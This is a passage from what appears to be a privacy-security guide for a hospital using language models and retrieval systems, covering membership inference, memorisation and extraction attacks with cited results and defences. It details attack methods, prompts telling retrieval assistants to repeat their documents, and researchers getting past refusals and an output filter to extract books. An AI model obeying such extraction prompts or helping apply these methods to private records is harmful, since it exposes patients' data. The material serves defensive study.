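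An outsider learns little from discovering that someone's record is in the archive of a general hospital that has treated most people in town. But if the supplier fine-tunes a model only on cases from the hospital's HIV clinic, an outsider who discovers that someone's record was used learns that person's diagnosis. The team should rate the sensitivity of the exact set of records used to train the model, because a small selection can be more sensitive than the archive it came from.

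*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes membership inference from what a model reveals about people in general. If a model trained on a hospital's records learns that a visible trait often accompanies a disease, anyone can use that fact to guess that people with the trait have the disease, including people whose records the hospital never held. Leaving one patient's record out of the training data wouldn't prevent this.

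### A test between two hypotheses

*Scalable Membership Inference Attacks via Quantile Regression* (2023) describes membership inference as a choice between two hypotheses:

- H₀: the record x is not in the training set.
- H₁: the record x is in the training set.

The attacker calculates a score s(x) from the model's behaviour and flags the record as a member if the score exceeds a threshold τ. The simplest score uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text and is the logarithm of the perplexity defined earlier. Training lowers the loss on training records, so a low loss suggests that the record is a member.

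Two rates describe how well the attack works at a given threshold:

true positive rate (TPR) = P(s(x) > τ | x is a member)

false positive rate (FPR) = P(s(x) > τ | x is not a member)

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the attack miss more members. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

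The loss alone is a poor guide because some texts are easier to predict than others. A model may predict "The patient went home in good health" better than a case with a rare surname, even if only the case with the surname was in its training set.

### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues dealt with this by training shadow models, which imitate the target model but whose training data the attacker knows. The attack works like this:

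1. The attacker collects or generates data similar to the target's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models, each on part of this data.
3. The attacker queries the shadow models with records that were in their training sets and records that weren't, and labels the outputs accordingly.
4. The attacker trains another model to tell the two kinds of output apart, then applies it to the target's outputs.

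The researchers tried this on classifiers they had trained on 10,000 records of retail purchases through Google's and Amazon's online services. Median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's. On a dataset of hospital stays in Texas, accuracy was over 70%. The attacker saw only the models' outputs and didn't know which learning algorithms the companies used.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, improved the method by judging each record against its own baseline. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, trains many shadow models, half of them on data that include the record. It measures each model's confidence p in the correct output for that record and converts it to

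φ = ln(p / (1 − p))

These values roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker fits one normal distribution to the models trained with the record and another to those trained without it. The attacker then queries the target model and calculates

Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ; μ_out, σ_out²)

Here N is the height of the bell curve at φ, and μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. A value of 7 means that the target's output is seven times as likely if the record was in its training set as if it was not. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more members at a given false positive rate than one based on the exact likelihood ratio, which LiRA approximates.

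Suppose the target model gives φ = 3, a confidence of about 95%, for two case summaries. For a summary of a very unusual reaction, shadow models trained on the record average 3 and those trained without it average 1, with both standard deviations equal to 1. The likelihood ratio is e², or about 7.4. For a routine summary, the averages are 3 and 2.8, so the ratio is only 1.02. The same confidence is therefore evidence of membership only for the unusual case.

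LiRA takes a lot of compute because the attacker has to train new models for each batch of records. A version that needs less compute trains models only on data without the record, then checks whether the target model is unusually confident on the record compared with them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its true positive rate was at most 20% lower in relative terms than the full version's.

### Why average accuracy misleads

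Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have an average accuracy of 50.05%, but only the first is a serious threat.

The same problem affected a real attack on an image classifier, which used loss alone and had an average accuracy of 60%. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. The attack was much better at ruling images out, since every image in the 1% with the highest loss was a non-member.

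Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a low false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of the members in that image dataset, while the best earlier attack found 2.2%. The gap was much smaller on a language model trained on Wikipedia text, where LiRA found 1.4% and the best earlier attack found 1.1%.

### What a flag is worth

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms if few candidates are members. Let π be the share of candidates that are members. The probability that a flagged record is a member is

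P(member | flag) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose an attack has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, and the attacker tests 10,000 people's records:

| | 1% are members | Half are members |
|---|---|---|
| Members among the 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Members flagged | 10 | 500 |
| Non-members flagged | 99 | 50 |
| Chance that a flagged record is a member | 9% | 91% |

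The attack is equally good in both columns, but the attacker starts with a different π. If someone tests the whole town against the HIV clinic's data, most of the people flagged will never have been there. An employer who has seen an employee enter the building several times starts with a much higher π, so a flag could make the employer nearly certain that the employee's record is in the data.

A threat model should state what the attacker is likely to know beforehand. False alarms can also hurt people. If a gang uses this attack to look for an informant, it may kill someone who isn't in the file.

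### The limit set by differential privacy

Differential privacy limits every such attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The limit follows from the definition given earlier. Let D be a training set with the record, D′ the same set without it, and S the set of all trained models for which the attack would flag the record. The true positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], and the false positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]. Putting these into the definition gives

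TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

At a false positive rate of 1%, with δ small enough to ignore, ε = 1 limits the true positive rate to 2.7%. With ε = 8, the right-hand side is 2,981%, which is no limit at all. Applying the definition to the models for which the attack would not flag the record gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − (1 − FPR − δ) / e^ε

For ε = 8, this comes to 99.97%, so the guarantee still permits an almost perfect attack.

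The guarantee also limits how much a flag can change the attacker's mind. If δ is negligible, a flag can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε:

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest chance of membership after a flag, starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 99.97% |

A large ε can still limit attacks at very low false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, ε = 8 limits the true positive rate to about 3%. But a hospital that cites ε = 8 as proof that nobody can identify its patients is claiming far more than the guarantee provides. Known attacks may be much less successful than these worst-case limits allow, but the hospital would need attack tests to support its claim.

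### The dispute over pretraining data

Researchers disagree about how well membership inference works on the web text used to pretrain language models. Early results looked strong, with one attack reaching an AUC of 0.74 on Wikipedia text with a 30-billion-parameter model and 0.88 on copyrighted books with GPT-3. The researchers didn't know exactly what was in the training data, so they treated older texts as members and texts published after the model's training as non-members.

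Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) suspected that these attacks were detecting the age of the text. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, they tested five attacks on models trained on the Pile, a public collection with separate training and test portions, so members and non-members came from the same sources and periods. With models of up to 12 billion parameters, no attack scored above 0.6 on any source except code from GitHub.

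One reason they give for this is that developers usually train on web text only about once, so each document has little effect on the weights. AUC rose when models saw the data more often. Another reason is that documents share so much text that membership itself is unclear. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia articles outside the training set also appeared inside it. For GitHub code, the figure was 76.9%.

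Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, showed how serious the dating problem was. They trained a simple classifier to separate the supposed members from the non-members by counting words, without querying a language model. On WikiMIA, the Wikipedia benchmark, it reached an AUC of about 0.99, and the most useful words were years such as "2014" and "2023". On books, it relied partly on how contractions such as "didn't" were formatted.

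Matching publication dates didn't solve the problem. One benchmark used only books first published between 1850 and 1910, but volunteers had put some of them online later than others. The word counter separated the earlier uploads from the later ones almost perfectly, using the standard notices at the beginning and end of each book. It still scored 0.89 after the researchers cut the first and last tenth of each book.

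Newer work has the same flaw. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses patterns inside the model and reports an AUC of 0.996 on the version of WikiMIA with 32-word passages. The word counter got 0.988 on the same benchmark without using a model, so the result is little evidence that the attack detects memorised text. *G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on true facts and used later events and deliberately wrong answers as non-members. Its attack may be partly detecting that an answer is wrong or recent.

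### Stronger attacks at a larger scale

Duan and colleagues tested attacks that need little compute, so a stronger attack might have succeeded. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tested this in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025) by running LiRA on models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained over 4,000 reference models (also called shadow models) on random selections of web text, so members and non-members differed only by chance.

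LiRA clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 when the models saw each text once and trained on the standard 20 tokens per parameter. Under those conditions, the AUC was highest for a model with 85 million parameters (0.699) and only 0.553 for the billion-parameter model. It reached 0.753 for a 140-million-parameter model that saw about a million texts once, roughly a seventh of the standard amount. Repetition also helped the attacker. Training a small model twice on half the data raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744, with the same total amount of training.

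Among the 1,000 records that LiRA rated most likely to be members of one training set, 713 were members. Half of all the candidates were members, so being on that list multiplied a record's odds of membership by about 2.5. If only 1% of candidates had been members, the same increase in odds would have given a record on the list a roughly 2.4% chance of being a member.

The results for individual records were also unstable. Training the same kind of model again with the texts in a different order could reverse the attack's verdict on many of them. An attacker can't rely on such a verdict, even if the attack beats guessing on average. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were easier to detect.

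*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) is the most careful comparison so far. It uses OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters whose training data are public. The researchers matched members and non-members on wording and, where possible, on date and quality, and removed non-members that shared too much text with the training data. A word counter scored 0.50 on the resulting dataset, as it should if no obvious difference remains.

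Two of the 18 attacks tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them, among the simplest tested, divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, which corrects for repetitive writing. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, the AUCs of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best attacks' 0.18 lead over guessing.

The type of data mattered more than the training stage. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text. On average, detection improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters but not beyond. The evidence suggests that membership inference on pretraining data gives a modest signal on average, rather than failing across the board, but the signal is rarely strong enough to settle whether one ordinary web page was in the training set.

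### Can such an attack prove anything?

Authors and publishers also want to use membership inference to show that an AI company trained on their work. In a position paper, Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that it cannot prove this. A convincing proof requires a known false positive rate, which is how often the test would flag the work if the model had never trained on it. Measuring that rate would require training a second copy of the model without the work, and nobody outside the company can do that for a large model. Comparing the work with newer texts doesn't help either, for the reasons Meeus and colleagues found.

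Researchers have suggested several ways around the problem:

- An author can plant a random sequence in a work before publishing it. Suppose the author generates 1,000 sequences, picks one at random to publish and keeps the rest secret. If the model never saw the work, the published sequence has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest score. Meeus and colleagues recommend random sequences for testing attacks, but this can't help with works already in circulation.
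- Meeus and colleagues also suggest comparing texts from just before and just after the date when data collection ended. Writing style should barely change in those few days, so a sudden jump in scores would point to training. The user has to know the date and have enough texts on both sides of it.
- A model may reproduce a long passage that it could hardly have produced by chance. According to Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Zhang and colleagues themselves accept that such output could provide proof with a controlled false positive rate.

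The objection is strong in court, but it should do little to reassure a hospital, because a gang or an employer can act on a suspicion without knowing the false positive rate.

### The tokenizer as a witness

Tong, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, avoid training a second language model by attacking the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers build a tokenizer's vocabulary by repeatedly merging the pairs of symbols that occur together most often in a sample of text. Many companies publish their tokenizers so that customers can check how many tokens they are paying for.

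An unusual string that appears many times in a tokenizer's training data may become a token. OpenAI's tokenizers, for example, contain the token "davidjl", part of a Reddit user's name. To test whether a dataset was used, an attacker trains some shadow tokenizers with it and some without it, then checks which group shares more unusual tokens with the published tokenizer. Against a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, this attack reached an AUC of 0.771. A faster version, which needs only one shadow tokenizer, reached 0.740.

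This partly answers the objection about proof, because an outsider can feasibly build tokenizers without the disputed data. But the outsider still has to guess what the rest of the sample looked like. The developer may also have built the tokenizer from different text than it used to train the model.

The attack detects whole datasets rather than single records, and larger datasets are easier to detect. Removing rare tokens from the vocabulary weakens the attack but makes the tokenizer less efficient, and large datasets can remain detectable. The attack poses little risk to the hospital because fine-tuning on past cases normally leaves the tokenizer unchanged.

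### Fine-tuned models leak more

The hospital's past cases are more exposed than web text. A fine-tuning set is small, the model often sees it several times, and it comes at the end of training. The attacker may also have an excellent reference, because many organisations fine-tune a public model that anyone can download. The simplest attack of this kind compares the two models' losses on the same record:

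score(x) = loss of the public model on x − loss of the fine-tuned model on x

A text that is easy for every model gets a low score because both losses are small. A large difference suggests that the model learned this particular text during fine-tuning.

*LoRA-Leak* (Ran, He and colleagues, 2025) tested such comparisons on models fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. An earlier study had suggested that LoRA protects against membership inference. With Llama 2 and cautious training settings, the best attacks reached AUCs of 0.721 to 0.775 on three datasets, with the highest on medical exam questions.

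*Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) improves the same comparison. Fine-tuning on medical cases makes common medical terms much easier to predict, both in new cases and in those the model trained on. A few such terms can dominate the average difference without revealing anything about membership. The attack therefore slides short windows along the text and counts how many indicate membership, giving each window equal weight regardless of the size of the difference within it.

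Across eleven datasets, this attack averaged an AUC of 0.839, compared with 0.754 for the best rival. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2%. By the formula above, a flagged record would have a 13% chance of being a member if 1% of candidates are members, and a 94% chance if half are.

The attacker needs the model's loss on each token of the text. Anyone can calculate this if the hospital's supplier publishes the fine-tuned model. If the model stays on the supplier's servers, whether the attacker can get the loss depends on what the server software returns. Ran and colleagues note that the commercial services they looked at don't return the necessary values, but according to the study of the window-based attack, a widely used open-source server program can. The hospital would lose almost nothing if that option were turned off.

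An outsider can test whether a record is in the training data using only the model's answers. *Pop Quiz Attack* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turns each record into four multiple-choice questions and flags the record as training data if the model gets at least two right. Across six fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, the attack reached an average AUC of 0.873. The AUC was somewhat lower on synthetic medical records, at 0.815, and OpenAI's rules prevented a test of GPT-4o on them. Questions about text worked better than questions about numbers (0.880 against 0.755), so a quiz about a patient's symptoms may work better than one about doses.

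The threshold of two right answers is much too low for accusing anyone. If each of the four questions has four options, a model that knows nothing about a record will get at least two right 26% of the time by guessing. Requiring all four would cut that to 0.4%, but would also miss more records that are in the data.

These results are not directly comparable, but together they suggest which data are most exposed:

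| Test | Training data | Best average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | The Pile, about one pass | Below 0.6, except on code |
| Hayes and colleagues | Web text, one pass at 20 tokens per parameter | 0.699 |
| Shi and colleagues | OLMo 2, all stages | 0.68 |
| Ran and colleagues | Three fine-tuning sets | 0.775 |
| Window-based attack | Eleven fine-tuning sets | 0.839 |
| Pop Quiz Attack | Four fine-tuning sets | 0.873 |

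The figures for Duan, Hayes and Ran are each the highest for any one model or dataset under the conditions listed, not an average. Fine-tuning doesn't always leak this much. In OLMo-Detect, the best attack averaged only 0.67 on data from the final training stages. That data came from much larger collections than a hospital's.

### Reducing and measuring the leak

Ran and colleagues tested four defences. Two of them, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and leaving certain layers out of fine-tuning, reduced the leak while keeping the model useful. Neither weight decay, which keeps weights small, nor differential privacy did both. The Pop Quiz Attack also still worked, though less well, against instructions not to reveal data, a filter and differential privacy.

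The hospital can measure its own risk far better than an outsider can. Before fine-tuning, the supplier should set aside a random sample of cases that it never trains on. These cases are true non-members from the same departments and years as the training cases, so testers avoid the flaw that spoiled the early studies. The testers can then run the strongest known attacks and report the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% or lower.

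Testers need enough held-back cases to measure the false positive rate they are interested in. With 100 cases, a rate of 1% is a single case. Measuring a rate of 0.1% with any confidence requires several thousand. Testers should also keep each patient's records on the same side of the split, because one patient's notes may share much of their text.

### Asking a retrieval system

Membership in a retrieval corpus can be easier to detect than membership in training data, because the system puts the retrieved passage straight into the prompt and the model doesn't have to remember it. An attacker who asks the right question can therefore get an answer that depends on a single document.

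Xu and colleagues describe several attacks that test whether a record is in the corpus. MIA-RAG uses specially written prompts. An attacker might paste in a passage from the memo and ask whether the retrieved documents contain it. S²MIA compares the text in question with the system's output. If the attacker supplies the first half of the memo and the assistant continues with details from the second half, the memo is probably in the corpus.

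In the interrogation attack, the attacker asks questions that the system can answer only if it has the document. An attacker with a copy of the pharmacist's memo could ask questions that a doctor might ask, such as which ward reported the reaction, whether the patient was also taking another drug, and how soon the symptoms began.

A simple calculation shows why several questions are better than one. Suppose the attacker asks yes-or-no questions, and the assistant answers 90% correctly if it has the memo and 50% if it doesn't. Suppose also that the answers are independent:

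| Questions | Correct answers needed for a flag | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 10 | 9 | 74% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 16 | 96% | 0.6% |

An attacker could ask 20 questions in one shift. If 1% of the documents they test are in the corpus, a document flagged after 20 questions has about a 62% chance of being in it.

In a real hospital the answers wouldn't be independent, because a search that finds the memo for one question will probably find it for the next. Other documents may also contain the same facts. The drug guidelines might mention the usual symptoms, for example, so an answer about symptoms isn't evidence that the memo is there. A careful attacker would choose details that appear nowhere else and practise on invented memos to learn how often the assistant guesses correctly.

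### Why a filter is not enough

A filter can look for prompts that ask what the retrieved documents contain, or that include long pasted passages. This may catch crude versions of MIA-RAG and S²MIA. It is much less suited to the interrogation attack, which uses ordinary questions. The assistant is meant to answer questions from documents, and any answer that only one document could supply reveals that the document is in the data.

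The stronger control is to check each user's permissions before the search and search only the documents that user is allowed to read. Someone without access to the memo then gets the same answers whether or not it is in the corpus. Xu and colleagues list AC-RAG as a system that enforces such permissions in detail. The check must also cover cached answers, because an answer cached for a doctor could otherwise reveal the memo's contents to someone else.

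Permissions don't stop people who are entitled to search the memos, such as a doctor who is curious about a neighbour. To detect such misuse, the hospital can log which documents each question retrieves and look for users who repeatedly reach the same patient's documents without treating that patient. A limit on the number of questions low enough to stop an attack that needs only 20 would get in the way of normal work.

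The same methods can help the data's owners. Xu and colleagues report that S-RAG and SMA adapt membership inference for privacy audits and for tracing the source of an answer. After the pharmacist deletes the memo, for example, a tester could ask the assistant the 20 questions again. Correct answers would suggest that a copy has survived in the index, in a cache or in another document. Wrong answers wouldn't prove that every copy is gone, since the search may have missed one.

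## What text can be drawn out of a model or a retrieval store?

An attacker with neither a copy of a record nor stolen vectors may still be able to get the record's text by asking for it. In such an extraction attack, a language model can repeat passages that its weights retained from training, and a RAG system can repeat passages that its software has just copied into the prompt. The answers may look identical, but the hospital needs different defences for each source.

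### How memorisation grows

A model has memorised a passage if someone can reconstruct the passage from it. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a training passage and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A failed test does not rule out memorisation, because another prompt might succeed.

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, then used membership inference to pick out the parts the model had probably memorised. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered gigabytes of training data from several models and found a way to make ChatGPT repeat training text despite its safety training.

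Larger models memorise more. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, tested this with 1,000 passages that each appeared only once in the training data. They gave each model 50 tokens, generated 20 continuations, and checked whether the most probable one matched the next 50 tokens exactly:

| Model | Parameters | Exact matches |
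|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 19.8% |
| GPT-Neo | 1.3 billion | 50.8% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 58.7% |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 70.6% |

The passages came from a benchmark whose makers chose fairly easy examples, so these models have not memorised half or more of their training data.

The same study measured the effect of repetition in fine-tuning, which is closer to the hospital's situation. The researchers fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on company emails, 2,000 of which contained a phone number that they would later try to recover. They then gave each model the text before the number and took its most likely continuation. The share of numbers recovered depended on how often the email had appeared in training:

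| Model | Once | Twice | Three times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 94.4% |

Some of the phone numbers in the "once" column may have appeared more than once, because people often put their number at the end of every email. The attacker also needs the text that comes before the number. That text may not be hard to guess in a hospital, where letters tend to follow a template and the attacker may only have to fill in the patient's name.

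### Telling memory from a lucky guess

A model can complete "The patient was discharged in good" without having memorised any particular record. Testers therefore need a passage that is too long and too specific to guess. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate the chance that a model produces the next 50 tokens exactly, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to each one:

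p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Even if the model gives every correct token a probability of 90%, p is only about 0.5% for a 50-token passage. The researchers count a passage as extracted if p is at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token. Models rarely assign such high probabilities to 50 tokens in a row unless they were trained on that text.

To check this threshold, they ran the same test on books published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, the most predictable passage had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion, far below the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books. In one book, it could complete only a few famous quotations, including verses from the King James Bible, and it had probably learned these from other sources.

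### Books in open-weight models

Cooper and colleagues applied this test to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They started a new test every ten characters in each book, then calculated the share of the text that fell within at least one extracted passage.

For most models and most books, the share was very small. Llama 3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection that the books came from. But it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and about 96% of the first Harry Potter book. The table shows the share of two books that each model would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%:

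| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

All three models trained on both books. Size doesn't explain the whole difference, since the two Llama models are almost equally large. Memorisation also varied between companies' models. At the usual 0.1% threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% to 6% for similar-sized models from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

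Longer prompts let the researchers extract more text. They could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens. When they gave the model just the first few words of the Harry Potter book and had it continue from its own output, it produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1.

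A low average can therefore hide a few records that the model has memorised completely. When the hospital tests its fine-tuned model, it should report the worst results for individual patients as well as the average.

### Books in production models

Companies that offer models as online services add safeguards against repeating copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such services in August and September 2025. They gave each model a short extract from the opening of a book, then repeatedly asked it to continue. Their measure counts only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, in the right order, as a share of the whole book. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book:

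| Model | Share recovered | Requests to continue | Cost of those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers had to get around their safeguards. The other two models continued the text when asked. The researchers chose different settings for each model to recover as much text as possible, so the table can't be used to rank the models by risk. All four models are now old, and newer services may behave differently.

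Most attempts to extract text from the 13 books tested recovered 10% or less, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books. No model could continue a novel published in July 2025, after the models were trained, which supports the claim that they had memorized the other text.

Small percentages can still be a lot of text. The 4.0% extracted from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, far more than a typical case summary. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so it may have memorised later chapters too.

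Famous books probably appear many times in web data, in whole or in part, but a patient's record normally doesn't. The results for books are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would memorise a record it saw once, and the phone-number experiment is better evidence.

### Does a membership test help the attacker?

Suppose an attacker knows the start of a case summary and gets 20 different continuations from the model, at most one of which is right. Membership inference seems like the obvious way to choose among them, because it is meant to recognise training text.

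Al Sahili and colleagues compared ways of choosing among a model's possible continuations and found that none did much better than picking the most probable one. With the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, the most probable continuation was the right text 50.8% of the time, and the best of ten other scoring methods raised this to 51.0%. On a larger set of 15,000 passages, the figures were 49.0% and 49.2%.

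The tests were somewhat more useful for deciding whether to trust the chosen text. On the larger set, an attacker who accepted 5% of the wrong answers could identify 39% of the right ones using the model's own probabilities and 45% using the best method. A hospital can make both steps harder by not returning token probabilities. That wouldn't have stopped the phone-number attack, which used only the model's most likely answer.

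### Protecting what a model has learned

Removing duplicates is the easiest defence. A hospital may hold the same paragraph in a discharge summary, a letter to the family doctor and a clinic note. A program can find exact copies by comparing hashes, but it needs a measure of similarity to find copies with a new date or greeting. In the phone-number experiment, Qwen 2.5 revealed 94% of the numbers that appeared five times in its training data and 45% of those that appeared once. Removing duplicates could therefore roughly halve the leak, but much would remain.

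Differentially private training also protects text that appears only once. The definition given at the start applies to anything the finished model outputs. If a model trained without a record would output a certain text with probability q, a model trained with the record outputs it with probability at most

e^ε × q + δ

Suppose the text is a patient number of ten random digits, so that q is one in ten billion. With VaultGemma's guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and its very small δ, each attempt to extract the number has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Even ε = 8 with the same δ would limit that chance to about one in three million, although ε = 8 permits almost perfect membership inference. The protection is much weaker for facts that are easy to guess. If the secret is one of ten equally likely diagnoses, q is 10%, and with ε = 2 an attempt could still succeed up to 74% of the time.

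VaultGemma's guarantee covers one training sequence at a time, so developers still need to remove duplicates from the training data. Privacy also greatly reduces the model's quality. Sinha and McKenna put its performance at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier. A hospital could accept that performance for sorting letters, but probably not for advice on drugs.

An output filter compares each answer with protected text and blocks long matches. It is easy to add to a finished model, but the memorised text stays in the weights, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the filter. A filter can also miss reworded text, and Ahmed and colleagues found a way around one on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For a high-tier training set, a filter should be a second line of defence.

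### Why a retrieval system gives up its documents

The developer of a RAG system instructs the model to use the retrieved passages, and a doctor using the system often wants one quoted. The model cannot reliably distinguish a doctor who needs the wording of a dose limit from someone copying the corpus.

Private text can leak without an attacker. In an example from *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), a user asks a medical assistant about the common side effects of radiation therapy. The search returns a confidential document, and the answer includes details of an identifiable patient.

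An attacker's question usually has two parts. One makes the search return useful passages, and the other tells the model to repeat them. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini repeated more of the retrieved text than two smaller open models did, probably because the GPT models follow instructions better. Upgrading a hospital's model may therefore not make its documents safer.

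### One record or the whole corpus

An attacker who wants one known record needs only a few well-chosen questions. Someone who knows that Mrs Hale was on ward four in March can ask about drug reactions on that ward, and a single answer may be enough to expose her record.

Someone who wants to copy the corpus has a different problem, because they don't know what it contains. They need questions that keep returning new passages. If each of B questions retrieves k passages from a corpus of N, the share they can reach is at most

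B × k / N

Suppose the hospital's corpus has 48,000 chunks and each question retrieves ten. Even if no chunk came up twice, 1,000 questions would reach only 21% of it.

*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (2024) describes an early attack in which researchers told the model to repeat its retrieved text. It worked on all 25 custom GPTs they tried (versions of ChatGPT to which users had added their own files). With 100 questions, they recovered 41% of a 77,000-word book verbatim, but only 3% of a corpus of about 1.6 million words. The size of the corpus matters far more in this kind of attack than in retrieval poisoning.

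Later attacks use earlier answers to choose each new question. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated this with free software that runs on a home computer. IKEA asks ordinary-looking questions about topics in the corpus's field instead of asking for copies, then concentrates on topics similar to those that brought useful answers. Yao, Zhang and colleagues developed RAGCrawler in *Connect the Dots* (2026). It also asks ordinary questions, but keeps a map of the facts it has collected and looks for gaps. If it has collected side effects for three drugs but dose limits for only two, it asks about the third drug's limit.

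Yao and colleagues compared RAGCrawler with IKEA and RAG-Thief, an attack that asks the model to repeat its passages and builds each question on the last answer. They used four collections and four language models. With 1,000 questions, the average share of documents reached was:

| Attack | All 16 combinations | Hardest collection (COVID-19 research) |
|---|---|---|
| RAGCrawler | 66.8% | 49.4% |
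| IKEA | 46.1% | 18.2% |
| RAG-Thief | 9.6% | 10.2% |

Applying these figures to a hospital requires correcting for two features of the test. The researchers cut each collection to 1,000 documents and retrieved ten per question, so the attacker had ten chances for every document. They also counted a document as reached if the search returned it, even if the answer revealed little of its text.

The researchers built a new assistant from the text that each attack collected and asked it questions about the original documents. On a collection of scientific papers, IKEA reached 51% of the documents, but the assistant built from its results could answer fewer than 2% of the questions. The assistants built from RAGCrawler's results answered between 38% and 53% on the three collections tested.

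The ranking of the attacks also depends on the system. RAG-Thief got nothing from GPT-4o mini, but *LeakDojo* (2026), which used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, found that RAG-Thief extracted more than IKEA did. In Yao and colleagues' tests with Llama 3.1 8B, RAG-Thief reached 15% of documents on average, and 58% when the system rewrote each question before searching. Many products rewrite questions to improve results, and developers may not realise that this can also help an attacker.

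### What a benchmark adds

Qi and colleagues compared six attacks under the same conditions, in a benchmark known as KE-Bench. Their retrieval score is the number of different passages retrieved, divided by the total number retrieved with repeats. It measures how little an attack repeats itself, not how much of the corpus it recovers:

| Attack | No defence | With a minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|
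| DGEA | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| Random embeddings | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| CopyBreak | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | 24.5% | 31.3% |
| Random words | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |

In the hospital, 200 questions would retrieve 2,000 chunks. A score of 60.9% would mean 1,218 different chunks, about 2.5% of the corpus.

DGEA constructs strange strings of words whose embeddings lie far from everything it has already found. This works well unless the system discards passages that aren't similar enough to the question. IKEA uses natural questions, which still retrieve passages under this rule. Its score rose, perhaps because the rule removed some repeated passages from the total. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.5 or more stopped nearly all the attacks but also discarded many passages that ordinary users needed.

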